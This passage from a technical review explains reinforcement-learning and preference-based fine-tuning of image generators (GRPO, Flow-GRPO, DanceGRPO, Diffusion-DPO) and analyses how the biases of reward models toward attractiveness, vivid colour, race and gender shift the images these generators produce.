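DDPO and DPOK started a line of work that now centres on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that came from language models. In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) brought it to current image generators. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that research on GRPO for image and video generation has grown very quickly since mid-2025.

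GRPO generates a group of $G$ pictures for one prompt and compares their scores $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Each picture gets an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The four images A, B, C and D in the Bradley-Terry example scored 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. Their mean is about −0.63 and their standard deviation 1.10, so their advantages are 1.11, 0.84, −0.70 and −1.25. Training makes the steps that produced A and B more likely and the steps that produced C and D less likely.

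Subtracting the mean suits a reward model trained on rankings, because it removes the arbitrary constant that such a model can add for each prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation can make a difference too small for anyone to care about move the generator as strongly as an obvious one. For example, the advantages would be the same if the four scores had been 0.006, 0.003, −0.014 and −0.020.

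Flow models posed another problem for GRPO, because their usual sampler is deterministic after the initial noise and so has no random steps to make more or less likely. Both teams added randomness without changing the overall distribution of pictures. In Flow-GRPO, a step of size $h$ becomes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

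The first two terms on the right are the ordinary step. Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current mixture. The sampler removes slightly more of this noise than usual, then adds fresh random noise $z$ to keep the total amount of noise on schedule. Because $z$ is random, two pictures can now start from the same noise and end up different.

The update itself maximises

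$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\delta,1+\delta)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a step under the current generator divided by its probability under the version that made the picture. The clipping removes any further gain once the update has made a good step more than $1+\delta$ times as likely as before. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives nearly the same procedure, without the KL term, as the generic recipe for flow models.

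Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using groups of 24 pictures. They made the training pictures in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which sped up training more than fourfold. The 10-step pictures had colour drift and blurred detail, but comparisons within a group still gave a useful signal. This may be a weakness for realism, because the reward model scores skin, hair and fabric in pictures that lack much of the fine detail.

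Every step in generating a picture receives the same advantage, even if the early steps set a good composition and the later ones drew a bad hand. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists this among the severe difficulties of applying GRPO to images.

DanceGRPO, from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, starts every picture in a group from the same noise and trains on a random 60% of the steps. It can also combine several reward models by calculating a separate advantage from each and adding them, so a model with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate. Xue and colleagues combined rewards because generators tuned only on HPS-v2.1, an updated HPSv2, tended to make unnatural, "oily" pictures. Adding a CLIP score for prompt match kept more of their realism. On the open generator FLUX, training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised the HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered the CLIP score from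 0.405 to 0.376. Training on both rewards gave an HPS score of 0.343 and a CLIP score of 0.427.

The two teams disagree about the KL penalty. Xue and colleagues leave it out by default because they saw little difference in performance without it. The penalty also made little difference to the score when Liu and colleagues tuned on PickScore, which rose from 21.72 to 23.41 without it and to 23.31 with it. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. DanceGRPO may need the penalty less, since the teams used different generators and rewards, but similar scores aren't enough to show this because the average score can barely change even when variety is lost.

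### What the KL penalty aims at

DPOK and Flow-GRPO both try to raise the score while keeping the generator close to its base model. For a given prompt $c$, the idealised objective is to find the distribution of images $p$ that maximises

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(c,x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{base}}), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right]$$

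The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the solution, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. First put both terms under one average:

$$J(p) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}\right]$$

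The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z(c)$ be its total over all images, and define

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)\;e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

Then the objective becomes

$$J(p) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p^*) + \beta\log Z(c)$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $p = p^*$. The best generator therefore multiplies the base model's probability for each image by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

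With a large $\beta$, the multipliers are all close to 1 and the generator barely changes. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability moves to the highest-scoring images. Lai and colleagues warn that this reduces diversity and can lead to instability or reward hacking. DDPO and the default form of DanceGRPO correspond to a $\beta$ of zero, although in practice training stops long before the generator produces only top-scoring images.

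The ideal solution to the penalised objective cannot produce an image that the base model never makes. Such an image has a probability of zero in the formula, and multiplying by a high reward leaves it at zero. Tuning can, however, make rare kinds of pictures common.

In practice, training only approximates this solution. The network may be unable to represent it, and DPOK's penalty on the individual steps can be stricter than a penalty on the finished pictures. Flow-GRPO also weighs its penalty against normalised advantages, so its coefficient of 0.01 for PickScore is not the $\beta$ in the formula. The solution still shows which way the objective pushes the generator.

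### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization uses the same solution in reverse. If a generator is the best response to some reward, then its probabilities reveal that reward:

$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

An image has a high implied reward if tuning has made it more likely than it was under the base model. The last term is the same for all images of one prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. Putting the implied reward of the generator in training into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

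$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

Here $x^w$ is the image the rater preferred and $x^l$ is the other one. The loss falls when the generator raises the probability of $x^w$ relative to that of $x^l$, with both measured against the base model's probabilities.

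For diffusion models, calculating the probability of a finished image is expensive. Diffusion-DPO avoids this by working with the path from noise to image. In the derivation that Lai and colleagues set out, a mathematical bound replaces the whole path with a single randomly chosen noise level. The program adds the same noise $\epsilon$ to both images and asks the network to predict it. Let $e_\theta = \lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$ be the error of the network in training and $e_{\text{base}}$ that of the base model. The loss is then

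$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\lambda_t\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{base}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{base}}^l)\big]\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\lambda_t$ a weight for the noise level. Training lowers the error on the winner and raises it on the loser, so the network becomes better at denoising toward the kind of image that wins. It doesn't have to generate any pictures during training or run a reward model. A variant called D3PO takes its noisy images from the generator's own denoising process, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains.

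Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall even when the network gets worse at denoising both images. Suppose the base model has an error of 1.0 on each image. If the network's error drops to 0.9 on the winner and stays at 1.0 on the loser, the expression in square brackets is −0.1. If its errors rise to 1.2 on the winner and 1.4 on the loser, the expression is −0.2, which gives a lower loss. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) still presents this loss as the standard extension of direct preference optimization to diffusion models.

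Xue and colleagues compared the routes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with HPS-v2.1 as both the reward and the measure of success. Their version of direct preference optimization collected new pictures during training:

| Method | HPS-v2.1 score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.239 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.241 |
| DDPO | 0.297 |
| ReFL | 0.357 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 |

DanceGRPO's developers ran this comparison, which measures how much each method raises the score it trains on. A higher place in the table is therefore not evidence of more natural pictures. When Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for PickScore, Flow-GRPO also came first. In their comparison, direct preference optimization did better when the researchers refreshed its pictures every 40 steps than when they all came from the original model.

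Training the generator without a separate reward model removes one source of error, but the generator still learns the raters' preferences. If those preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule and the pairs cover enough kinds of images, the ideal result is the same $p^*$ as before.

### When would the result match real photographs?

Let $p_{\text{real}}(x\mid c)$ be the distribution of real photographs that fit a prompt. Setting $p^*$ equal to it and solving for the reward gives

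$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

No other reward makes the ideal tuned generator reproduce the real distribution. The ratio compares how common a kind of picture is among real photographs with how common it is in the base model's output. A kind that the base model makes too rarely needs a high reward, and one that it makes too often needs a low reward. The formula doesn't depend on whether a picture is attractive, or even on whether it looks real on its own. A perfectly convincing portrait should get a low reward if the base model already makes too many like it.

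There is no reason to expect people's answers to "Which do you prefer?" to produce this reward. Raters compare two pictures without knowing how often the base model makes each kind or which $\beta$ the developer will choose. If the base model already matched real photographs exactly, the correct reward would be the same for every picture of a prompt, so any consistent preference would move the generator away from real photographs.

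An invented example, with numbers that come from no experiment, shows how far. Suppose that for some prompt the base model makes plain and glossy pictures equally often. When raters see one of each, 60% prefer the glossy one. A reward model that has learned this perfectly gives all glossy pictures the same score and all plain ones a lower score, with a gap of

$$r_{\text{glossy}} - r_{\text{plain}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

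With $\beta = 0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds of a glossy picture by $e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$. The odds were even before, so the share of glossy pictures becomes $57.7/58.7$, or 98.3%. Four in ten raters prefer plain pictures, but fewer than one in fifty pictures is plain. Other values of $\beta$ give different results:

| $\beta$ | Odds of a glossy picture | Share of glossy pictures |
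|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98.3% |

Best-of-N has a similar effect. With six pictures to choose from, the result is glossy unless all six are plain, which gives 98.4%.

Suppose that one in five real photographs for this prompt is glossy. For the tuned generator to match that share with $\beta = 0.1$, 46.5% of raters would have to prefer the glossy picture. With $\beta = 1$, 20% would have to. Neither figure depends on how much people like gloss. A developer who happened to get the right share could lose it by changing $\beta$.

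GRPO's normalisation would discard the size of the preference. In a group with equal numbers of plain and glossy pictures, every glossy picture gets an advantage of 1 and every plain one gets −1, whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer the glossy ones.

The same amplification can also reduce faults. Suppose the base model draws a malformed hand in 30% of its pictures, and 60% of raters prefer a picture with a well-formed hand, all else being equal. Tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces the share of malformed hands to 0.7%. Real photographs contain very few such hands, so amplifying this modest majority preference makes the generated pictures more like them. However, if malformed hands tend to appear in glossier pictures, raters may prefer those pictures despite the hands, and tuning will then amplify both the gloss and the malformed hands.

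## Do rankings and learned scores favour natural images?

Tuning amplifies whatever raters tend to choose, so its effect on naturalness depends on what they choose. Some of the clearest evidence comes from faces. Mannering and colleagues tested people's preferences between real photographs, so differences in generation quality could not affect the choice.

### Choosing between real faces

The researchers recruited 51 people online and kept the responses of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The participants believed that AI had generated all of them, but two faces in every set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a public collection of celebrity portraits. The other two came from a generator trained on that collection. One group ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, the participants rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness,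 trustworthiness and familiarity.

The main analysis excludes the generated faces and compares the two photographs in each set, subtracting the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked one from that of the higher-ranked one. If attractiveness had no influence, these differences would average about zero. The average was positive under both instructions, with p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.) The differences were larger when people ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity weakened the bias without removing it. Faces that looked trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiar faces did not tend to rank higher.

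These p-values don't show how much attractiveness matters compared with realism. A simulated leaderboard gives a better idea. Public leaderboards often turn votes between pairs of images into Elo ratings, a system that came from chess. It is the Bradley-Terry model in other units, since the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

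From each set, the researchers took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, and treated photographs and generated faces as two competing generators. Over 10,000 simulated tournaments, the generated faces led by about 124 points on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The team then reversed the selection:

| Faces compared | Mean attractiveness (real, generated) | Ranked by fidelity | Ranked by aesthetics |
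|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive photographs, more attractive generated faces | 34.1, 67.9 | Generated faces lead by 117 | Generated faces lead by 131 |
| More attractive photographs, less attractive generated faces | 63.5, 53.7 | Generated faces lead by 3 | Photographs lead by 24 |

The second row is more informative about naturalness. When people ranked by fidelity, photographs did no better than generated faces, even though the photographs were also more attractive. Perhaps people couldn't tell the two apart, in which case a ranking could hardly reward realism. The two rows are not symmetrical, however, because the gap in attractiveness is 34 points in one and 10 in the other. The researchers present the simulation as a constructed scenario that reveals a weakness, and don't claim to have measured distortion in any real leaderboard.

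With only 47 participants split between two instructions, the study gives stronger evidence that the bias exists than that the wording changes it. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given a face a high rating because they had just put it first. None of the photographs had the label "blurry", but photographs in a set could still differ in quality. In celebrity portraits, good lighting, make-up and retouching can improve both the face and the picture, so a person who ranked them by quality might seem to be ranking them by attractiveness. The study also used only faces, so it can't show whether attractiveness would outweigh a defect such as a hand with six fingers.

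Another reason an honest answer about fidelity might favour attractive faces is that they may have more perceived realism than plain ones. Mannering and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Makowski and colleagues, who showed people only real photographs but asked them to label each as real or AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more likely people were to think it was real. Even if its portraits looked real, though, a generator that made only attractive people would have poor distributional match.

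### Attractiveness in the learned scores

To find out whether reward models had learned this preference, Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity portraits and used an editing network to change one attribute at a time, such as "young", "pale skin" or "attractive". With 40 attributes and four random strengths for each, this made 16,000 images. The team scored them with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how strongly each score rose or fell with the strength of the edit:

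| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlation with another attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |

CLIP, the starting network for several of these models, showed no such pattern, which suggests the preference came from training on human choices. ImageReward's figure may be lower because its raters' instructions emphasised fidelity more than taste, or because it started from a different network. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each image, the correlation with attractiveness generally fell, and for ImageReward it disappeared.

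An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also change its make-up, apparent age or sharpness, so the researchers scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data included real images. The correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. On 50,000 faces from five generators, the correlations for the four most affected reward models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. For the newer FLUX.2 Klein, none was above 0.19. Attractiveness is therefore only one of many influences on the scores of ordinary output. It is also fairly easy to correct for. When the researchers adjusted each score in proportion to predicted attractiveness, every correlation fell to 0.11 or less.

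Optimisation can still turn a modest influence into a large change. The researchers used ReNO, a method that raises the score by adjusting the generator's starting noise without changing its parameters. They prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1 on each of 5,000 images. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images had moved away from what the prompt asked for. With SDXL-Turbo, another generator, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

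The attractiveness figures are estimates from a network that agreed with human labels on 81% of test photographs. But the optimisation never used that network, so it could not directly exploit the network's mistakes. Three passes of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, and a small face generator on PickScore, similarly made the faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

One pair of images shows how this preference can favour the less natural image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) drew an "attractive" face with misshapen irises, odd teeth and overly smooth skin. GPT-Image-2 (2026) drew an "unattractive" version with no obvious faults. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion face higher. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

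### Colour and brightness

Many papers remark on the colours that a given score favours, but few measure them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) write in the introduction to *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that tuning exploits a preference for reddish tones in HPSv2, for purple images in PickScore and for overexposed areas in ImageReward, but they give no figures for this.

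Measuring colour is not hard. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks several simple statistics that reward hacking can push to extremes. If R, G and B are the red, green and blue values of a pixel, three of these statistics are averages over all pixels of

$$\text{brightness} = 0.299R+0.587G+0.114B,$$

$$\text{saturation} = \frac{\max(R,G,B)-\min(R,G,B)}{\max(R,G,B)}, \qquad \text{whiteness} = \min(R,G,B)$$

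A dusty red pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 has a brightness of 0.52, a saturation of 0.5 and a whiteness of 0.4. These statistics could be used to test the remark about overexposure. Settling the remarks about red and purple would require a measure of hue, because swapping a pixel's red and blue values leaves its saturation and whiteness unchanged.

The best evidence on colour concerns how vivid it is. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) studies inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. For each task, the base model made 16 candidates. A reward model picked the best and the worst, and direct preference optimization trained the base model on those pairs. GPT-4 then marked the results, with higher marks for brighter light, more complex composition and more vivid colour:

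| Base model | Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Both base models produce stronger colours when tuned with HPSv2 than with PickScore, but the gap is 10.6 points for BrushNet and only 1.2 for FLUX.1 Fill. The comparison leaves out the untuned models, so it doesn't show whether HPSv2 strengthened the colours or PickScore weakened them.

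To see whether the raters' choices were the cause, the same study had GPT-4 score 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training data. In the HPSv2 data, winning images scored 4.1 points higher than losing ones for colour, 3.6 for composition and 1.4 for brightness. In Pick-a-Pic, the data behind PickScore, all three differences were within 0.25 points of zero. This is a good explanation for why HPSv2 gives vivid images higher scores. It doesn't explain why PickScore would give muted images higher scores, because if raters don't care about colour, a score learned from their choices shouldn't depend on it.

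In a different setting, however, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* that tuning on PickScore cut "colour energy" to 55% of the base model's level. A global colour change explained only 8% of the gain in score, so correcting the colours afterwards would leave most of what PickScore had changed.

Much of that change was surprisingly uniform inside the network. Meral and colleagues froze the base model and added a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, the same for every prompt and starting noise. They chose these numbers to imitate the tuned model, without using any reward. This reproduced 91% of the PickScore gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 96% of the HPSv2.1 gain on FLUX.1-dev. The fixed numbers interact with the prompt inside the network, so they can have different effects on different pictures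 rather than giving them all the same look. For example, the same method recovered 94% of the gain from training a model to render requested words, which differ from prompt to prompt.

### Smooth or overly detailed?

Shen, Li and colleagues also write that reward models tend to prefer smooth images with little detail. They take this from earlier work, including that of Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, who offer a theoretical argument for it. In their account, the information in an image $v$ consists of the part that it shares with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and everything else, written $I(v\mid t)$. CLIP's score then behaves roughly like

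$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. If the image contains nothing else, the score is $4/\sqrt{4\cdot4}=1$. If it also contains 12 units of texture, atmosphere and background, the score falls to $4/\sqrt{4\cdot16}=0.5$, although the image matches the prompt just as well. This is a simplified model, as CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities. It also describes a network trained to match captions, and further training on human preferences may teach the network to value detail.

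Ba and colleagues had a language model expand prompts from Pick-a-Pic and used strong generators to make richer images from them. They then tested how often each score ranked the richer image above the image that a user had preferred for the original prompt. CLIP did so in 52.8% of pairs, ImageReward in 58.0%, HPSv2 in 71.6% and PickScore in 75.4%. The claim that scores penalise detail therefore has some support for CLIP, which hardly favoured the richer images, but HPSv2 and PickScore usually ranked them higher. Where a score ranked the richer image lower, it may not always have been wrong, because the researchers assumed that the richer image was better instead of asking people.

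Tuning experiments support this. When Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone, a measure of detail based on JPEG compression fell from 313 to 280 and training collapsed. They judged by eye that tuning on PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour, while tuning on HPSv2 changed the tone and added little detail. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) reports that PickScore tended to add texture to pictures from FLUX.1-dev and that HPSv2 seemed to sharpen fine detail and the rendering of light and shadow. It also reports that the tuned pictures often contain too much detail.

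The inpainting findings on PickScore seem to conflict. The first version of *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PickScore as favouring simple compositions with few details. The conflict may come partly from the word "detail", which can mean the number of things in a picture or the texture of their surfaces. For example, a picture of one apple on a bare table has a simple composition even if every pore in the apple's skin is visible.

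Too much texture is no more natural than too little. There is fairly strong evidence that HPSv2 rewards vivid colour, since the pattern appears in both the raters' choices and tuned models, but much weaker evidence that preference scores in general reward smooth surfaces. These comparisons are of whole images, so a score could still favour smooth skin while rewarding texture elsewhere.

### Can the scores spot a fault?

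The biases so far concern style and appearance. For structural soundness, Hong and colleagues compared HPS with other scores on their 202 pairs of clean and faulty images:

| Score | Clean image higher | Faulty image higher | Tied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 118 | 0 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 94 | 0 | 53% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 24 | 92 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 62 | 7 | 68% |

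Accuracy counts a tie as half a success. Random guessing on 202 comparisons would give between 87 and 115 successes about 95% of the time. The result for HPS is within that range, so it is compatible with guessing. The Aesthetic Score, which predicts beauty without using the prompt, falls below the range because it rated the faulty image higher more often than chance would. Perhaps the faulty images in this collection were prettier. In one example, for a prompt describing a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290.

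UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to rate images, has a different weakness. It gave the same score to almost half of the pairs, and a tie does not train the generator to favour the clean image. When the scores differed, it was right 78% of the time.

ImageReward did best of the four, which again fits its raters' guidelines' emphasis on correct bodies, but it was still wrong on 31% of the pairs. The test doesn't isolate the faults, because the two images in a pair are separate pictures and other differences between them may have affected the scores. The faults are also mostly structural, so a score that detects them could still miss plastic skin or impossible light.

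### Race, gender and sexualised images

Preference scores can also affect distributional match. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to test how the scores affect the way people are depicted. They generated full-body images of men and women from six ethnic groups in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. They then used an automatic classifier to check for sexual content before and after optimisation.

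Across three generators, optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These figures include mild cases, because the researchers counted everything above "neutral" on the classifier's four-level scale. The proportion of bare skin also rose, and the increase was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. The prompts did not request undressing, but the optimised images included sexualised poses and nudity. PickScore had the largest effect of the scores tested.

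A second experiment used prompts that specify an occupation but no race or gender. The researchers searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt for a doctor at work in a hospital. They then optimised that noise for each score. They classified the people shown by using CLIP to compare each image with portraits of real people who had stated their own race and gender. Of the images that initially showed people who were not White, 89.2% changed to show White people with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images that initially showed White people almost always continued to do so.

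Drift back to the generator's usual output can't alone explain this movement, because the direction of optimisation matters. When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, the images mostly kept their original race, and HPS and ImageReward turned some others into images of Black people. Some of the movement might still have come from the unusual starting noise. If a generator rarely draws a Black female doctor for a neutral prompt, almost any change to the noise could bring back its usual output.

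The effect on gender differed between two studies. One team used ImageReward with prompts that included occupations and found that more than 39% of the images that showed women changed to show men. Mannering and colleagues saw the reverse when they applied ReNO with HPSv2.1 to 300 portraits generated from prompts for a face, where 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. The difference may come from the reward models or from the occupations in the first team's prompts.

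Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored matched sets of images that differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the scores tended to favour the gender more common in each job. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) studies related preferences in HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, it found racial and gender preferences in the human choices used to train HPS and PickScore, so at least part of the bias probably comes from the raters.

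Tuning would amplify a score's preference even if it followed employment statistics, just as it amplifies a preference for gloss, so the images could become less realistic. Suppose that 70% of the people in an occupation are women and the base model matches that share exactly. If pictures of women score 0.2 higher on average, ideal tuning with $\beta=0.1$ raises their share to about 95%.

ReNO adjusts each picture separately and doesn't retrain the generator, so these percentages don't predict how large the changes from fine-tuning would be. The classifiers may also make more errors for some groups than for others. But the experiments show which changes raise the scores, and fine-tuning rewards the same changes. Mannering and colleagues saw some of them when they fine-tuned their face generator on PickScore. The fine-tuning often changed faces that were not White into White ones.

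### When a biased score still helps

A score can have all these biases and still make pictures more natural on average. Whether it does depends on how the features that it favours relate to naturalness. Let $N$ be the naturalness of a picture and $G$ another feature, such as gloss. Measure both in standard deviations from the average for a prompt, and suppose that the reward is

$$r = aN + bG$$

If $\rho$ is the correlation between $N$ and $G$ among the available pictures, then

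$$\text{corr}(N,r) = \frac{a+b\rho}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\rho}}$$

When this number is positive, choosing pictures with higher scores also raises average naturalness. When it is negative, naturalness falls, even though $a$ is positive and the score directly rewards it. Suppose gloss counts three times as much as naturalness, so that $a=1$ and $b=3$, and a program picks the highest-scoring of eight pictures. If both features follow normal distributions, the expected change in naturalness is:

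| Correlation between naturalness and gloss | Expected change in naturalness |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.99 standard deviations |
| 0 | +0.45 |
| −0.5 | −0.27 |

A perfect measure of naturalness would give an improvement of 1.42. A heavily biased score can achieve much of that if glossy pictures tend to be more natural, and it still helps if glossiness and naturalness are unrelated. In this example, it reduces naturalness once their correlation falls below −1/3.

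The correlation is likely to depend on the generator. A weak generator's prettier pictures may well have fewer faults too. With a strong generator, most pictures may already be sound, so the prettiest may stand out mainly for their colour and polish. Results from Hong and colleagues fit this explanation. They tuned two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro on HPS and had GPT-4o judge the pictures. Realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452 for the 1-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.547 to 0.475 for the 7-billion-parameter model, while aesthetics scores rose for both. The test covered only two versions of one generator and used an AI judge, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

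The starting point also matters for colour, because more vivid colours make a dull picture more natural only up to a point. According to *Follow-Your-Preference++*, BrushNet already produces vivid pictures, while FLUX.1 Fill produces plain ones. On one of the benchmarks used by Shen, Yuan and colleagues, training with HPSv2 raised GPT-4's overall mark for BrushNet by 0.5 points, compared with 3.3 for PickScore. For FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 raised the mark by 0.8 points and PickScore by 0.3. The gains for FLUX.1 Fill are small, and the marks also cover beauty and prompt match, but the results suggest that the same bias can suit one base model better than another.

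Some biases in a reward model have no effect on tuning. If the model gives lower scores to old men and the prompt asks for an old man, every picture in a GRPO group gets roughly the same deduction, which disappears when the program subtracts the group's average. If the prompt asks only for a doctor, the pictures in the group may show people of different ages, and the same bias makes old men rarer. The remaining pictures may well have better hands and more believable skin, so average realism can improve while the set as a whole becomes less representative of real doctors.

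## What happens when one score judges both the image and its match to the text?

If a prompt asks for a doctor, a preference score has to reflect both whether the picture shows a doctor and whether it is a good picture. How these combine into a single number depends partly on how the score uses the prompt.

### How the prompt enters the score

CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 compare a list of numbers for the prompt, $t$, with one for the picture, $v$. The score is $t\cdot v$ divided by a constant, and the network that produces $v$ never receives the prompt. If $\bar t$ is the average of $t$ over all prompts, then

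$$t\cdot v = \bar t\cdot v + (t-\bar t)\cdot v$$

The first term is the same for a given picture whatever the prompt, so it can act as a general score for looks. Only the second term measures how well the picture fits this prompt rather than others. Training on human choices can change both terms, and the loss does not separate them. If raters usually choose the prettier picture, the first term can come to favour pretty pictures for every prompt, even one that asks for an ugly picture.

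ImageReward uses BLIP, which combines the words and the picture earlier, through cross-attention. The network divides the picture into patches. For each word, it calculates a weight for every patch and adds up the patches' features:

$$h = \sum_j a_j u_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $q$ comes from the word, $k_j$ and $u_j$ come from patch $j$, and $d$ is the length of $q$. The word "red" can draw mainly on the patches that show a coat. BLIP can also compare two separate lists, as CLIP does, which lets us compare the two designs directly. Ba and colleagues found that on pairs ranked by Pick-a-Pic users, BLIP matched the user's choice 63.3% of the time with separate lists and 63.9% with cross-attention.

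HPSv3's vision-language model processes the words and the pieces of the image as one sequence and can relate any of them to any other. It can handle much more complicated prompts than CLIP, but its score may still not reflect how well the image matches the prompt.

### How looks can pay for a missing dog

Suppose a score simply adds a mark out of ten for prompt match to a mark out of ten for looks. The marks below are invented:

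| Prompt | Picture | Match | Looks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs on a beach | Both dogs under a flat grey sky | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Two dogs on a beach | One dog at sunset | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| A blurred, grainy snapshot of two dogs on a beach | Both dogs, blurred and grainy | 9 | 2 | 11 |
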